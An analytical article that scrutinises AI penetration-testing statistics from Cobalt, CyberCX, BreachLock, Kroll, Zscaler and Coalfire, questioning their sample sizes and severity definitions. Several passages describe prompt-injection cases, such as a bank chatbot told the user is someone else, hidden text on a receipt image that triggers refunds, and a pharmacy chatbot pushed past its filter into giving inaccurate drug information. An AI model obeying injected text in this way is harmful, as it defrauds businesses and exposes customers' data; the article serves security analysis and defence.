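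The result holds up reasonably well even if the table covers only the newest tests. The relevant total is then the serious share of those tests, which was between 30.5% and 33.5% in the half-and-half example. Without prompt injection, the share is between 28% and 33%, still far above 12%.

The bottom row of the table covers the two-fifths of findings that belong to types Brinkley doesn't list, and about 32% of these are serious too. Brinkley announces four quadrants but describes three, omitting the one for rare and less severe types. The unlisted findings can't all belong there, because if every one came from a type with a serious share below 28%, the overall serious share would be at most 30.5%. The gap between that and the reported figure is only a handful of findings, so this is only a hint that the table leaves out at least one type that testers often rate serious. Conventional flaws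 such as SQL injection are the obvious candidates, since the table doesn't include any.

### From SQL injection to prompt injection

Prompt injection ranked third in Cobalt's chart for 2024, behind SQL injection and insecure output handling. It has since risen from about 19 of 165 findings to 151 of 402. The increase is far too large to be due to chance, even if a few clients had many findings each.

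SQL injection has lost first place, but its share of findings may not have fallen. Cobalt doesn't give the new share, and there are enough unlisted findings for it to have kept its 2024 share of 19.4%, which would be 78 findings. If the table covers all the LLM tests since 2022, it must include the 32 or so SQL injections from 2024. Those alone would be 8% of the 402 findings, more than sensitive information disclosure, which Brinkley counts among the frequent types. Since the table doesn't list SQL injection, either it covers a shorter period or Brinkley left conventional flaws out of it.

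Brinkley says the risks of LLM applications are "additive, not substitutive", meaning that a product with a model in it keeps the old flaws and acquires new ones. The counts are compatible with this. If each table covers one year, findings other than prompt injection rose from 146 to 251. But Cobalt presumably ran more LLM tests in the later year, and it hasn't published the number of findings per test, which we would need to tell whether the new flaws add to the old ones or replace them.

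Several things could have changed the mix, separately or together:

- Developers may have removed more of the conventional flaws before the testers arrived.
- The SQL injections of 2024 may have come from a few badly built applications whose owners didn't order another test, or fixed them.
- The applications may have changed. Brinkley mentions injections hidden in files that a model retrieves, and a product that reads more outside documents offers more places to hide them.
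- Testers may now spend more of their time on prompt injection, or clients may more often order a test of the chat box alone.
- Testers may file the same attack differently. One that enters through the prompt and ends in the database could have been an SQL injection in 2024 and a prompt injection a year later.
- The two tables may not be comparable, because they cover different periods or because one of them omits conventional flaws.

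A switch to a newer OWASP list is an unlikely cause. The 2026 table still uses names from the 2023 list, such as insecure plugin design and model theft, and a switch would probably have lowered the count of prompt injections anyway.

Cobalt has shifted its emphasis back and forth between familiar flaws and prompt injection. In 2025 Ollmann stressed SQL injection and other old weaknesses. In the summer of 2026 the firm called prompt injection the "undisputed heavyweight champion" of LLM flaws, and in November it published a post titled *AI's Biggest Security Risks Are Increasingly Familiar Flaws*.

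The survey offers a rough comparison with what goes wrong outside tests. Of the 450 respondents, 19% said their organisation had had a security incident involving AI or LLMs, 18% weren't sure and 19% preferred not to answer. Among those with an incident, 44% named shadow AI (staff using AI tools their employer hasn't approved), 41% improper output handling, 41% data or model poisoning, 35% supply chain problems and 34% prompt injection. These add up to 195%, so respondents could evidently name more than one, and Brinkley is wrong to say that shadow AI caused 44% of the incidents.

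Prompt injection was the most common finding in tests but only fifth in the survey. The survey percentages come from about 86 people, though, of whom 29 named prompt injection and 38 named shadow AI. Some of the difference also arises because a tester examining a client's chatbot can't find shadow AI, such as an employee pasting company accounts into an outside chatbot.

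## CyberCX's 2026 Hack Report: half of AI tests against a quarter of web tests

CyberCX, part of the consulting group Accenture, tests systems for businesses and governments, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. According to the download page for its *2026 Hack Report* (2026), the data cover 2023 to 2025 and include over 70,000 findings from more than 7,500 engagements (commissioned tests with an agreed scope) for over 1,400 customers. That is an average of about nine findings per engagement.

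CyberCX (2026) reported in a press release on 12 May that half of its penetration tests of AI applications had at least one severe finding, "almost double the rate of web application penetration tests". The rate across all its 2025 tests was 29%. The exact web rate, 26%, and the finer detail come second-hand from *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), a website's section-by-section summary of the full report.

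The synthesis contradicts the firm's press release on one point. It puts communications, media and technology companies above the average for severe findings, at 34.0%, while the press release lists them among the industries with the lowest rates. One of them must be wrong, so the details are a little less reliable than the headline figures. The web rate is probably right, since it fits "almost double" and Shadow AI Watch, a website on AI governance, gives the same number.

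The synthesis lists 23 types of test. These are the rates for ten of them:

| Type of test | Tests with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Active Directory | 78% |
| Social engineering | 77% |
| Denial of service (DDoS) | 75% |
| Internal network | 71% |
| Desktop software | 58% |
| Physical security | 51% |
| AI systems | 50% |
| External network | 26% |
| Web applications | 26% |
| Mobile applications | 16% |

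AI systems share seventh place, well behind Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages accounts and permissions on most corporate networks. Several of the higher-ranked tests give the attacker an advantage. An internal network test begins inside the company's defences, and a social engineering test can succeed if the testers deceive one employee. Web applications remain the natural comparison for AI systems.

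The table probably pools all three years. The synthesis also gives yearly rates for external and internal network tests, and their averages, 26.4% and 70.9%, match the table. The 2025 rates alone were 22.3% and 66.4%. In the press release, Liam O'Shannessy, an executive director at CyberCX, dates the AI result to "last year". Pooling hardly affects the AI rate, because the firm did little AI testing before then. The web rate for 2025 alone was 24.3%, so comparing AI and web tests within that year gives a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.9.

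### What the rate counts

Cobalt reports that 32% of its LLM *findings* are serious, whereas CyberCX reports that 50% of its AI *tests* had at least one severe finding.

The two measures differ widely in CyberCX's own figures for 2024. *Key security vulnerabilities revealed in 2025 hack report* (Mitchell, 2025) gives 2,500 severe findings among 26,000, from more than 2,500 tests, a serious share of just under 10%. The new edition gives a serious-test rate of 32.7% for the same year. The serious-test rate ignores minor findings, so CyberCX's AI result can't come from testers leaving out minor problems when they examine a chatbot. That practice may explain part of Cobalt's result.

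The rate also ignores how many severe flaws each test found, so it is not enough to support the press release's heading, "AI systems contain higher rates of severe vulnerabilities". If 50 of 100 AI tests found one severe flaw each and 26 of 100 web tests found three each, the AI systems would have 50 severe flaws and the web applications 78. This example is hypothetical, but CyberCX has given no count of severe findings per AI test that would rule it out. The synthesis mentions an average of three to four severe findings per engagement, but that can only apply to engagements with at least one, because otherwise severe findings would make up a third or more of all findings.

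For the 2026 edition, CyberCX also began splitting combined engagements, such as a web test sold together with a network test, and analysing each service separately. This noticeably changed the rates. According to Mitchell, the previous edition found severe vulnerabilities in over 80% of the internal networks tested in 2024. The new edition gives 72.4% for the same year. The drop would make sense if a severe finding in one half of a combined job used to count against both halves. The new method should make the AI rate more accurate, since a flaw in the web half of a joint job no longer counts against the AI half. But this depends on testers filing each flaw under the right half, and the boundary is not always obvious when a chatbot is inside a website.

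CyberCX has not published a fix rate for AI findings to compare with Cobalt's 38.4%. In CyberCX's *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026), a customer asked whether organisations were getting better at dealing with critical findings. O'Shannessy said they were but gave no figure.

### How many AI tests there were

Neither the press release nor the synthesis gives the number of AI tests, and the 50% figure isn't enough to infer it. Cobalt's percentages were specific enough to suggest totals of 165 and 402 findings, but any even number of tests, including two, can produce exactly half.

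The mix of CyberCX's work allows a rough guess at the number of AI tests. According to the synthesis, web, external network and internal network tests make up about three-quarters of the practice's work. That leaves about 1,900 of the 7,500 engagements for the other 20 listed types, an average of 94 each over three years. AI testing was new for most of that time. According to the full report, customer conversations about it went from "a handful in a year to a daily occurrence" within two years, though conversations don't necessarily lead to orders. CyberCX probably ran between a few dozen and about a hundred AI tests, but a surge of orders late in 2025 could have pushed the total higher.

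With *n* tests and a result of 50%, the usual 95% range is 50% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*). The table shows this range for three possible values of *n*, and its last column divides each end by the web rate of 26%.

| AI tests | 95% range | Ratio to web rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 1.5 to 2.3 |

The web rate is much more precise. Web tests are the most common of the three large services, so there must have been at least 1,900 or so, which puts the margin of error at about 2 percentage points or less.

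Even 20 AI tests would be decent evidence that AI systems do worse than web applications. If AI systems had the same 26% rate as web applications, the chance of 10 or more severe results in 20 tests would be about 2%. With 50 tests, the chance of 25 or more would be well under one in a thousand. It is much less certain that the AI rate is double the web rate, because a result of 25 in 50 tests would be consistent with anything from 1.4 to 2.5 times the web rate. As with Cobalt's findings, the real ranges are wider if a few customers account for many of the tests.

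### The recurring weaknesses

The full report lists seven kinds of weakness that CyberCX's testers keep finding in AI systems, but doesn't give their frequencies. The last column of the table below, which is not CyberCX's, separates flaws that let someone take data or act without permission from faults in what the model writes.

| Weakness | What testers found | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation inside the model's context | Prompts could overwrite who the user was and what they could access | Security |
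| Weak or missing guardrails | Models disclosed sensitive information or performed privileged actions | Security |
| Prompt injection | Hostile input led to wider access, stolen data or corrupted data | Security |
| Insecure adoption of new tool standards | Authentication problems in the connections between models and tools | Security |
| System prompt exposure | Models revealed their hidden instructions | Security, if the prompt holds anything sensitive |
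| No content filtering | Testers got profanity, hate speech and racism out of specialised chatbots | Content |
| Implicit bias | Output reflected gender, racial, age or disability bias, or just confirmed the user's assumptions | Content |

A bank's chatbot can illustrate the first weakness. When a customer asks for a statement on the bank's website, code on the server compares the account number with the customer's login and refuses if they don't match. Nothing the customer types can change that check. Suppose the bank then adds a chatbot with a tool that can fetch any account by its number, and the developer writes into the model's instructions that the user is customer 1042 and may see only that customer's accounts. The model now has to apply the rule, which it receives as text alongside whatever the user types. A user can type that the rule has changed, or that they are someone else, and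 if the model acts on this, they can get other people's accounts, because the server no longer checks who is asking. The remedy is to put the check back into the server's code, so that it refuses these requests whatever the model outputs.

Seen that way, this is an old flaw. Broken access control, the failure to enforce who may see what, is also the top category of severe flaw in CyberCX's web tests, at 26.0% in 2025. An organisation that knows how to fix it in a website can fix it in the systems behind a chatbot.

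Prompt injection is harder to remove. Dimitri Vedeneev, the Hack Report's lead author, and a colleague compare it to SQL injection in *Designing an Effective AI Risk Mitigation Strategy* (Vedeneev and Ma, 2026). But they point out that predictable input checks worked for conventional software because such software behaves the same way each time. They recommend monitoring, guardrails and some cleaning of the model's output, which reduce the risk without removing it. The full Hack Report describes guardrails as "extremely difficult" to get right.

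The tool connections mostly involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside data and software. On an ordinary website, the server controls access to the data and the visitor's browser mostly just requests it. With MCP, data can flow both ways, so the client also needs security controls that developers are used to building only on the server. CyberCX reports that this has led to a growing number of authentication problems, in which one side doesn't properly verify the other's identity.

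Content filtering failures and bias, by contrast, don't give an intruder access to anything. A customer-service bot that a tester provokes into abusive replies can embarrass its owner, and a biased model may treat people unfairly, which can be the more serious harm. Vedeneev and Ma divide the topics in roughly the same way, discussing bias under training data quality and the vetting of model suppliers, and prompt injection under application security.

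If testers rated content problems, such as offensive or biased output, high or critical, some of the 50% would not reflect weak security. CyberCX describes a severe finding as one through which an attacker could have hacked the organisation, and content problems should rarely fit that description. But the synthesis defines severe by how grave the consequences could be, which might include damage to a company's reputation. For content problems to explain the whole gap between the AI and web rates, they would have to be the only severe findings in 24 of every 50 AI tests that had one. Testers would have to rate such output unusually harshly for that to happen, though a few such cases are quite possible.

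### Speed, scope and first tests

CyberCX says in its press release that the high AI rate "likely reflects" haste. Organisations normally think through possible attacks while designing a system and test it before release, and CyberCX argues in the full report that these habits don't fit the pace of AI development. The explanation is plausible and comes from people who talk to the customers, but it can't be tested with the published data, which don't show how long a system took to build or which checks its developers skipped.

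The mix of industries can't explain much of the gap between AI and web tests. In 2025, the share of all tests with a severe finding ranged from 22.0% in financial services to 37.5% in manufacturing and construction. Even if every AI customer had come from manufacturing and construction, the 50% rate for AI tests would still be high.

Scope is a better candidate explanation for the gap. According to CyberCX's *Artificial Intelligence Penetration Testing*, the service covers conventional and AI-specific threats to language models and their supporting infrastructure and toolchains, including agents, programming interfaces, connectors and the databases where a model looks up documents. A test that broad has more places to find a severe flaw than a test of a small website. If the daily chance of finding a severe flaw were the same for AI systems and websites, a web test that finds one 26% of the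 time would need to be 2.3 times as long to reach 50% (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.74). CyberCX doesn't publish the length of its tests. A difference in length that large seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but on the same assumption, AI tests 50% longer than web tests would find a severe flaw 36% of the time.

Another possibility is that more of the AI tests were first tests. CyberCX's customers ordered more than five engagements each on average over the three years, so many of the web applications had probably been tested before, and their owners had fixed at least some of the severe flaws. Most AI systems were too new to have been through this. The fair comparison would be with web applications on their first test. CyberCX hasn't published that rate, but it is presumably above 26%.

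The rapid growth of software written by AI tools may also have affected both sides of the comparison. CyberCX has tested a significant number of systems built mainly by AI, often for organisations that had never developed software before. A website built this way but containing no model would presumably count as a web test. If such sites are as insecure as their origins suggest, they raise the web rate and make the gap look smaller.

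## BreachLock's 2026 report: every AI application had a listed flaw

BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report 2026* (2026), the fifth edition of its yearly report, came out in July and covers 4,970 penetration tests and 531,770 findings from the previous twelve months. It is the first edition with figures for AI applications. BreachLock reports that every AI application it tested had flaws on the OWASP list, that prompt injection came first at 28%, and that 12.7% of AI findings were critical or high severity. The firm's founder, Seemant Sehgal, says this rate is higher than for "cloud or anything else we test".

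### How many AI tests there were

BreachLock does not publish the number of AI tests, but it was probably about 100. The AI slice, which BreachLock labels "Emerging", is presumably the smallest in its chart of test types, at 2% of 4,970 tests. BreachLock also gives the percentage of AI applications with a flaw in each of the ten OWASP categories. Producing all ten percentages would take at least 78 applications, which is consistent with the estimate.

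It is less clear what BreachLock counts as an AI test. The firm describes these as its first formal ones, but its *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report 2025* (2025) already had a chapter on testing LLMs, which listed common weaknesses without figures. Both editions also report that 30% of healthcare tests included AI-powered systems. Healthcare made up about 5% of the tests in 2026, so roughly 75 healthcare tests would have involved some AI. That is about three-quarters of the number of dedicated AI tests, and it is unlikely that so many of those came from healthcare. BreachLock's testers have probably examined many AI features during ordinary web tests, and the flaws they found there would count as web findings.

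### 28% of what?

BreachLock's 2026 report gives 28% both as the share of tested applications with prompt injection and as prompt injection's share of findings. The chapter "LLM Pentesting Insights" says prompt injection was "present in 28% of tested applications", but a chart in the same chapter shows it at 28% on an axis marked "% of Total Findings", and a later chapter also gives it as 28% of findings. The firm's blog post *Security by the Numbers* (BreachLock, 2026) uses the figure both ways. Its July press release (BreachLock, 2026) uses the applications wording, which Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) repeats. Lagonsin's *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (2026) also gives the figure as a share of applications.

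The figure must be a share of findings, because the ten bars in the chart add up to exactly 100%. Shares of applications would total at least 200%, since BreachLock reports that every application had flaws in more than one category.

The chapter "Agentic AI Security" gives separate percentages for applications, which total 231%. The table lists them beside the shares of findings. BreachLock's text gives the first six shares of findings, and its bar chart shows the other four as 5%, 3%, 3% and 2%.

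| Category | Share of AI findings | Share of AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 28% | 42% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 18% | 37% |
| Excessive agency | 15% | 24% |
| Data and model poisoning | 12% | 14% |
| System prompt leakage | 8% | 10% |
| Supply chain | 6% | 22% |
| Improper output handling | 5% or less | 42% |
| Misinformation | 5% or less | 19% |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 5% or less | 12% |
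| Unbounded consumption | 5% or less | 9% |

So the press release understated how many applications had prompt injection, which was at least 42%. BreachLock ties that figure to two results, getting the model to reveal its system prompt and using its tools to reach internal systems, and other kinds of prompt injection may add to it. "LLM Pentesting Insights" makes the same mistake for excessive agency, which it puts at 15% of applications instead of 24%.

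The right-hand column is less reliable. BreachLock says the chapter mixes its own findings with "corroborated industry intelligence", but it words each percentage as a share of the applications it tested. It also seems to count some flaws twice. An extracted system prompt could count as both prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and instructions hidden in a document database appear under both supply chain and vector weaknesses.

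### What it takes to be on the list

A minor flaw is enough for an application to count towards the 100% figure. The OWASP list covers anything from an attacker taking over an agent to a chatbot confidently stating something false, which is listed as misinformation. Any current language model will occasionally state falsehoods confidently, so a tester who looks long enough should find misinformation in every application. Another category, unbounded consumption, includes the lack of a limit on how many requests a user can send. BreachLock even mentions missing security headers under misinformation. These headers are short instructions a web server sends to the browser to switch on extra protections, and testers have listed missing ones as minor findings in ordinary web reports for years.

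Testers also have a reason to report something. Sullivan (2025), writing for the consultancy TrustedSec in *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?*, explains that testers who find nothing critical or high-severity in a web application may still report low-severity and best-practice issues, because these issues give the client some value. The share of web applications with at least one flaw on OWASP's list for websites could also easily be close to 100%, but BreachLock doesn't publish that figure.

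The 100% figure also doesn't measure severity. If 12.7% of AI findings were critical or high, the other 87.3% were medium or lower. Suppose 100 applications had eight findings each, or 800 in total, and 102 of those findings were critical or high. Each application could have about one of these serious flaws, or twelve applications could have eight each and the other 88 only six between them. Every application would have a listed flaw in both cases. The serious-test rate, which CyberCX publishes for its AI tests, would distinguish the two cases.

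BreachLock compares the 100% with the average of about one critical or high finding per test across all its work, and takes the contrast as a sign that companies are not testing AI applications before release. But the first figure is the share of AI applications with any listed flaw, while the second is an average count of serious flaws. BreachLock also doesn't say how many of the applications were already in use. It advises clients to order an AI test before release, so some of these tests may have been the pre-release testing it says is missing.

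### 107 findings per test

The 12.7% may be more informative because, like Cobalt's 32%, it is the share of findings rated serious. But the rate BreachLock compares it with is questionable. BreachLock's 531,770 findings from 4,970 tests average 107 per test, while Cobalt's median is six and CyberCX's average is about nine.

Most of the 107 findings in a typical test probably come from automated tools that record the same problem on one machine after another. BreachLock attributes more than half of all findings to cryptographic failures, such as expired certificates and outdated encryption protocols. A single Windows setting, which leaves file-sharing traffic unsigned, accounts for 1,715 findings. BreachLock notes that large internal network tests produce high counts of this kind, and that this partly explains why law firms rank second by number of findings.

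Many of the findings aren't really flaws. BreachLock grades some as "informational", meaning that they only give an attacker useful background, such as which ports are open. It says 0.59% of findings in manufacturing were critical, but it also gives a figure of 9% that leaves out informational findings. If both figures describe the same tests, about 93% of the manufacturing findings were informational (1 − 0.59 ÷ 9).

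Other firms count more narrowly. Blaze Information Security's *2025 Annual Penetration Testing Review* (2026), for example, includes only weaknesses that its consultants confirmed through manual testing.

Reporting many minor findings lowers the share that are serious. One serious finding among 107 is 0.9%. CyberCX's 2024 figures also work out at about one severe finding per test, but among roughly ten findings, so the share is about 10%. At Cobalt, 12% of a typical six findings is about 0.7 serious findings per test. The three firms seem to find serious flaws about equally often, yet the serious share of their findings differs by a factor of more than ten.

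This makes the AI figure hard to interpret. An AI test examines one application, not hundreds of office computers with expired certificates. If the average AI test had one serious finding, the same as the average BreachLock test, a serious share of 12.7% would mean about eight findings in total. The share would then be 14 times the average only because AI tests produce fewer findings overall.

The table of categories allows a rough estimate of the number of findings per application. Improper output handling occurred in 42% of applications but made up at most 5% of findings, so applications averaged at least eight findings each (0.42 ÷ 0.05 = 8.4). At a serious share of 12.7%, that is an average of at least one serious finding per application. If the application percentages are right, AI applications had at least as many serious flaws as the average BreachLock test. They may have had several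 times as many, but BreachLock would need to publish the number of AI findings to confirm this.

Sehgal concedes that the sample is "early" but doesn't expect the direction to reverse. Figures from a single year can't show a direction.

### The missing web rate

BreachLock rated 12.7% of AI findings critical or high, but it doesn't publish the same figure for web applications, which would be the best comparison. It gives only the critical rate, which is 0.10% for web tests, 0.04% for internal networks, 1.34% for cloud audits and 0.17% overall. Comparing 12.7% with 0.10% would overstate the gap between AI and web findings, because only the AI figure includes high findings.

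A crude estimate puts critical and high findings together at about 0.55% of findings in web tests. Across all tests, critical findings are 0.17% of the total, and critical and high findings together are around 0.9%, about five and a half times as many. The estimate assumes the same ratio for web tests, but the true ratio may be quite different. BreachLock also rounds the average to "~1" serious finding per test, so even with that assumption the estimate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 0.8%.

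BreachLock doesn't give the number of findings per web test, so even an exact web rate wouldn't show how common critical flaws are in web applications. At ten findings per test, a critical rate of 0.10% would mean one critical flaw per hundred applications. At a hundred findings per test, it would mean one per ten. Either critical flaws are very rare in the websites BreachLock tests, or its web reports are also full of automated entries, and the comparison with AI applications depends heavily on which is true.

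### From 45% to 1% in a year

In its 2025 report, based on more than 4,200 tests, BreachLock rated 45% of findings critical or high, and Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure in *Pen Test Report Reveals Growing Attack Surfaces*. In the 2026 report the equivalent share is about 1%. Clients' software can't have improved that much, and BreachLock doesn't claim that it did. It concludes in 2026 that the data show "a persistent rise in Critical and High-severity findings".

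The firm must have changed what it counts, but it doesn't explain the change. It may have left out informational findings in 2025, when its severity chart had only four grades, from low to critical. AI applications, at 12.7%, would look much safer than ordinary software if compared with the 45% figure, but far worse if compared with the 1%.

The 45% doesn't fit the rest of the 2025 edition either. The slices of the severity chart are 34%, 29%, 20% and 17%, and no two add up to 45%, though 29% and 17% make 46%. The five industries with their own chapters made up 85% of the tests, and between 23% and 33% of each one's findings were serious. Weighted by number of tests, these industries contribute 24 percentage points to the overall serious share. Even if every finding in the remaining industries had been serious, the overall share would reach only 39%, unless those industries had far more findings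 per test than the others.

BreachLock's blog post on the results, *What Our Analysis of 4,200+ Pentests Reveals About Cyber Risk Across Industries* (2025), uses the 45% for a different claim, that 45% of the critical or high vulnerabilities could lead to a significant compromise. The post also puts the share of serious findings in healthcare at 60%, while the report puts it at 24%. The 60% seems to be the sum of the 43% of findings rated low and the 17% rated high.

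Some of the figures for 2026 appear to be old. All 16 percentages in the severity breakdowns for technology, banking, retail and healthcare are identical in the 2025 and 2026 editions. Two separate years of tests are very unlikely to have produced the same results in all four industries, particularly when the overall serious share fell from 45% to 1%. BreachLock also reported a 400% increase in critical API flaws twice, first in its announcement of the 2024 results, *Critical Risk Severities Across Assets and Industries Are on the Rise* (2024), and again in the 2025 edition. Two such increases in a row would mean 25 times as many critical API flaws within two years.

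The AI percentages can't have been carried over in this way, since the 2025 edition had none. But nobody outside BreachLock has checked them, and the industry figures suggest that the firm doesn't check its own reports very closely.

### Fix rates of 4.3% and 5.3%

BreachLock announces a new "Remediation Effectiveness Index" on the report's highlights page, but no chapter or table contains it. The only fix rates are in Sehgal's foreword, which gives 4.3% for all findings and 5.3% for critical ones. The report gives no separate fix rate for AI findings or for any other type of test.

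If 0.17% of the 531,770 findings were critical, there were about 900 of them, and a fix rate of 5.3% means clients resolved about 48. Cobalt's comparable fix rate across all its tests in 2025 was 69%, for high and critical findings together.

The age of the findings can't explain a gap this wide. BreachLock's data cover only the latest twelve months, so many findings were recent when they were counted. But Cobalt's clients took 104 days to fix half of their serious flaws. At that pace, with tests spread evenly over the year, BreachLock's clients would have fixed about 62% of their critical flaws by the end of it. For only 5.3% to be fixed, they would have to be working at a pace that takes roughly six years to fix half.

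BreachLock doesn't define "resolved". It may require a retest to confirm each repair, in which case a flaw that a client fixes without requesting a retest stays open on the platform. The small difference between the two rates also suggests that some repairs go unrecorded. Clients have little reason to repair thousands of informational entries but a strong reason to repair a flaw that gives an attacker full control, so the true repair rate should be much higher for critical findings than for the rest. The 5.3% probably mostly measures how often someone closes a record, though Sehgal treats it as a measure of repairs. The firm recommends that clients fix critical findings within 72 hours.

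## Kroll and other firms that publish a rate without a dataset

Unlike Cobalt, CyberCX and BreachLock, which at least outline the data behind their percentages, several firms publish a percentage and little else. Kroll gives the most specific figures of this kind. Its article *LLM Risks* (November 2024) reports that the firm's testers found a prompt injection flaw in 92% of AI assessments, and that 80% of those flaws were high or medium risk.

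### Eight months of tests in 2024

The 92% comes from a webinar that Kroll held on 25 September 2024, after eight months of LLM penetration testing. According to Kroll's *AI Security Testing* (2024), the webinar's replay page, the firm had tested OpenAI models, non-public models and systems that look up documents before they answer, and had compiled an anonymised dataset of the flaws from all these tests. The page gives two percentages but not the number of tests.

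Kroll also defined the figure more narrowly in September, when 92% was the share of "assessments with LLM findings" that had prompt injection. Read literally, that excludes assessments where testers found no flaw specific to language models. In the article seven weeks later, Kroll gave the same figure without that condition. If Kroll had done 40 assessments, and 25 had turned up some LLM flaw and 23 a prompt injection, the rate would be 92% by the first definition and 58% by the second. The two definitions give the same rate only if every assessment found an LLM flaw, which may have been the case, but Kroll doesn't say so.

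According to the webinar page, 38% of the assessments with LLM findings had more than one prompt injection flaw. The smallest number of assessments that gives both 92% and 38% is 13, with 12 and 5 respectively. A few slightly larger totals also work, and so does every total from 100 up. Cobalt's percentages narrowed the total much further because they had a decimal place. If Kroll's testers found prompt injection in 12 of 13 assessments, the 95% range for the true rate is about 67% to 99%. If they found it in 92 of 100, the range is about 85% to 96%.

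In July 2026 Kroll's sales page, *AI Security Testing Services*, still gave both the 92% and the 80%. The 92% appeared under the heading "Nearly 100% of Models Vulnerable to Prompt Injection", but Kroll tested clients' applications, many of which may have used the same few models.

In *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (27 May 2026), though, Kroll repeated the sentence from the sales page almost word for word but gave no percentage, writing only that assessments "frequently" found a prompt injection flaw. Kroll gives no reason for the change. The rate may have fallen, or Kroll may have thought the 2024 tests too old to cite. Kroll completed over 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025 alone, enough to calculate a new rate to within about five percentage points, but it hasn't published one.

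### High or medium

Cobalt and CyberCX group high findings with critical ones. Kroll groups high with medium, so its 80% is not the share of findings that were serious. In Cobalt's 2026 figures, 34.4% of prompt injections were serious. Kroll's testers could have rated the same proportion high and another 46% medium, or hardly any high.

Multiplying 92% by 80%, which gives about three-quarters, does not give the share of applications with a high or medium injection flaw, because the 80% is a share of flaws and some applications had several. Suppose that 12 of 13 applications had 20 injection flaws between them, 4 of them low risk. If each of the four was the only injection flaw in its application, 8 of the 13 applications (62%) had a high or medium one. If all four were in applications that also had worse injection flaws, 12 of the 13 (92%) did.

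### What an injection flaw is worth

Kroll explains in the 2024 article why the ratings vary so much. If a user tricks a chatbot into saying that two plus two is five, and nobody else sees the answer, the flaw does little harm. The harm grows with what the application allows the model to do. Kroll's example is a model that searches a database for the user. If the model's database account can also change records, and only a line in the prompt forbids this, anyone who tricks the model can change them. Kroll therefore also recommends checking each request before it reaches the database and using an account with no permission to make changes. Testers could reasonably rate the same prompt injection low in an application with these defences and high in one without them.

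Two of Kroll's client cases from the 2026 article show how much a flaw's severity depends on the job the model does. In the first, a retailer had automated its refunds. Customers uploaded a picture of their receipt, a model checked it against the purchase records, and the application either paid out or sent the request to a member of staff. Kroll's testers added text to the picture that made the model immediately approve a refund that should have gone to staff. The model had no access to the company's wider systems, as far as Kroll describes it, but it could release money, and a fraudster could have repeated the attack until someone noticed. Kroll expected a significant financial impact if the client had overlooked the flaw.

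In the second case, a voice agent on a customer support line verified callers by asking about their past transactions, and could then reset their passwords. A successful injection could therefore expose a customer's transactions, including the answers to the security questions, and let the attacker take over the account. Kroll calls a password change probably the highest level of compromise, but doesn't report that its testers achieved one. It concluded that the design suited the client's tolerance for risk, because human agents had verified callers in the same way for years.

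The risk also depends on what people do with the model's answers. Another client, an online pharmacy, had a chatbot that answered questions from a database of drug fact sheets. The chatbot could only produce text, but Kroll's testers got past the filter in front of the model and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs, which a patient might act on.

Kroll picked these cases to illustrate its service, so they don't show how common such applications are, but they make the 80% figure harder to apply to anyone else. A testing firm whose clients mostly automate refunds and account access would rate many more injection flaws as high severity than one whose clients run chatbots that answer questions about opening hours, even if the models were equally easy to trick.

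### Rates of 100%

Zscaler, a cloud security company, reports in its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) that every AI system it tested had a critical vulnerability. The result comes from red teaming, in which a firm attacks a system to see how it fails. Zscaler used large-scale scans, so the figure isn't comparable with one from commissioned pentests. The scans made about 222,000 attacks across more than 25 corporate environments, and about 199,000 of the attacks ran without error. The median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes. Zscaler doesn't date the scans, though the report's figures on AI traffic are for 2025.

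Many of the tests behind Zscaler's result have little to do with breaches. The systems failed most often on bias (49%) and staying on topic (47%), compared with 33% for privacy violations. Zscaler announced the result under a heading about systems "Vulnerable to Breach at Machine Speed". CIO Dive, a trade publication, wrote that companies' AI tools "remain highly vulnerable to cyberattacks", then listed biased and off-topic responses among the failures.

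Zscaler also sorts the failures by type. Security is the most common, with "64 pairs (67.3684%)", which implies 95 pairs in total and 31 without a security failure. Zscaler doesn't define a pair. If each pair is a separate system, about a third of the systems had only critical failures of other kinds, such as unsafe content or straying from the task. If several pairs can belong to one system, every system may have had a security failure.

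The scale of the scans also pushes the rate towards 100%. With 222,000 attacks on 95 pairs, each pair received about 2,300. If each attack had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a critical failure, 2,300 of them would cause at least one 90% of the time. Scale can't be the only reason, because the very first test found a critical vulnerability in 72% of the companies. But the 100% figure treats a system that fails once in a thousand attempts the same as one that fails every other time. The failure rate per attack would distinguish them, and Zscaler publishes such rates by attack strategy, from 10% to 60%. However, its chart gives the same sample size, 135,443, for all eight strategies, which would total more than a million attacks rather than 222,000.

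Coalfire, another security company, provides even less detail. It says in *100% Hacked* (2025), the press release for a new range of AI security services, that it has hacked 100% of the generative and agentic AI applications it has tested. It doesn't say how many it tested or what counts as hacking one. In the same press release, the chief executive of Albert Invent, a client, says that Coalfire's tests "proved that we were prepared". Perhaps the tests at Albert Invent didn't involve an AI application, or perhaps Coalfire counts an application as hacked even when its owner sees no cause for concern.

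The figure reached the trade press within ten days. SiliconANGLE (2025) called the press release a report that "documented" Coalfire's success. It also quoted Apostol Vassilev, a research supervisor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, telling a conference that "there was a success rate of 100%". A reader would reasonably take this as a government scientist endorsing a measured result.

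### What a prevalence rate can support

Kroll's 92% is good evidence that a competent tester will probably find a way to inject instructions into an LLM application. A company planning such an application should assume that someone will succeed and limit what the model can do when that happens. The missing sample size hardly matters for this advice, which would be the same if the true rate were 70%.

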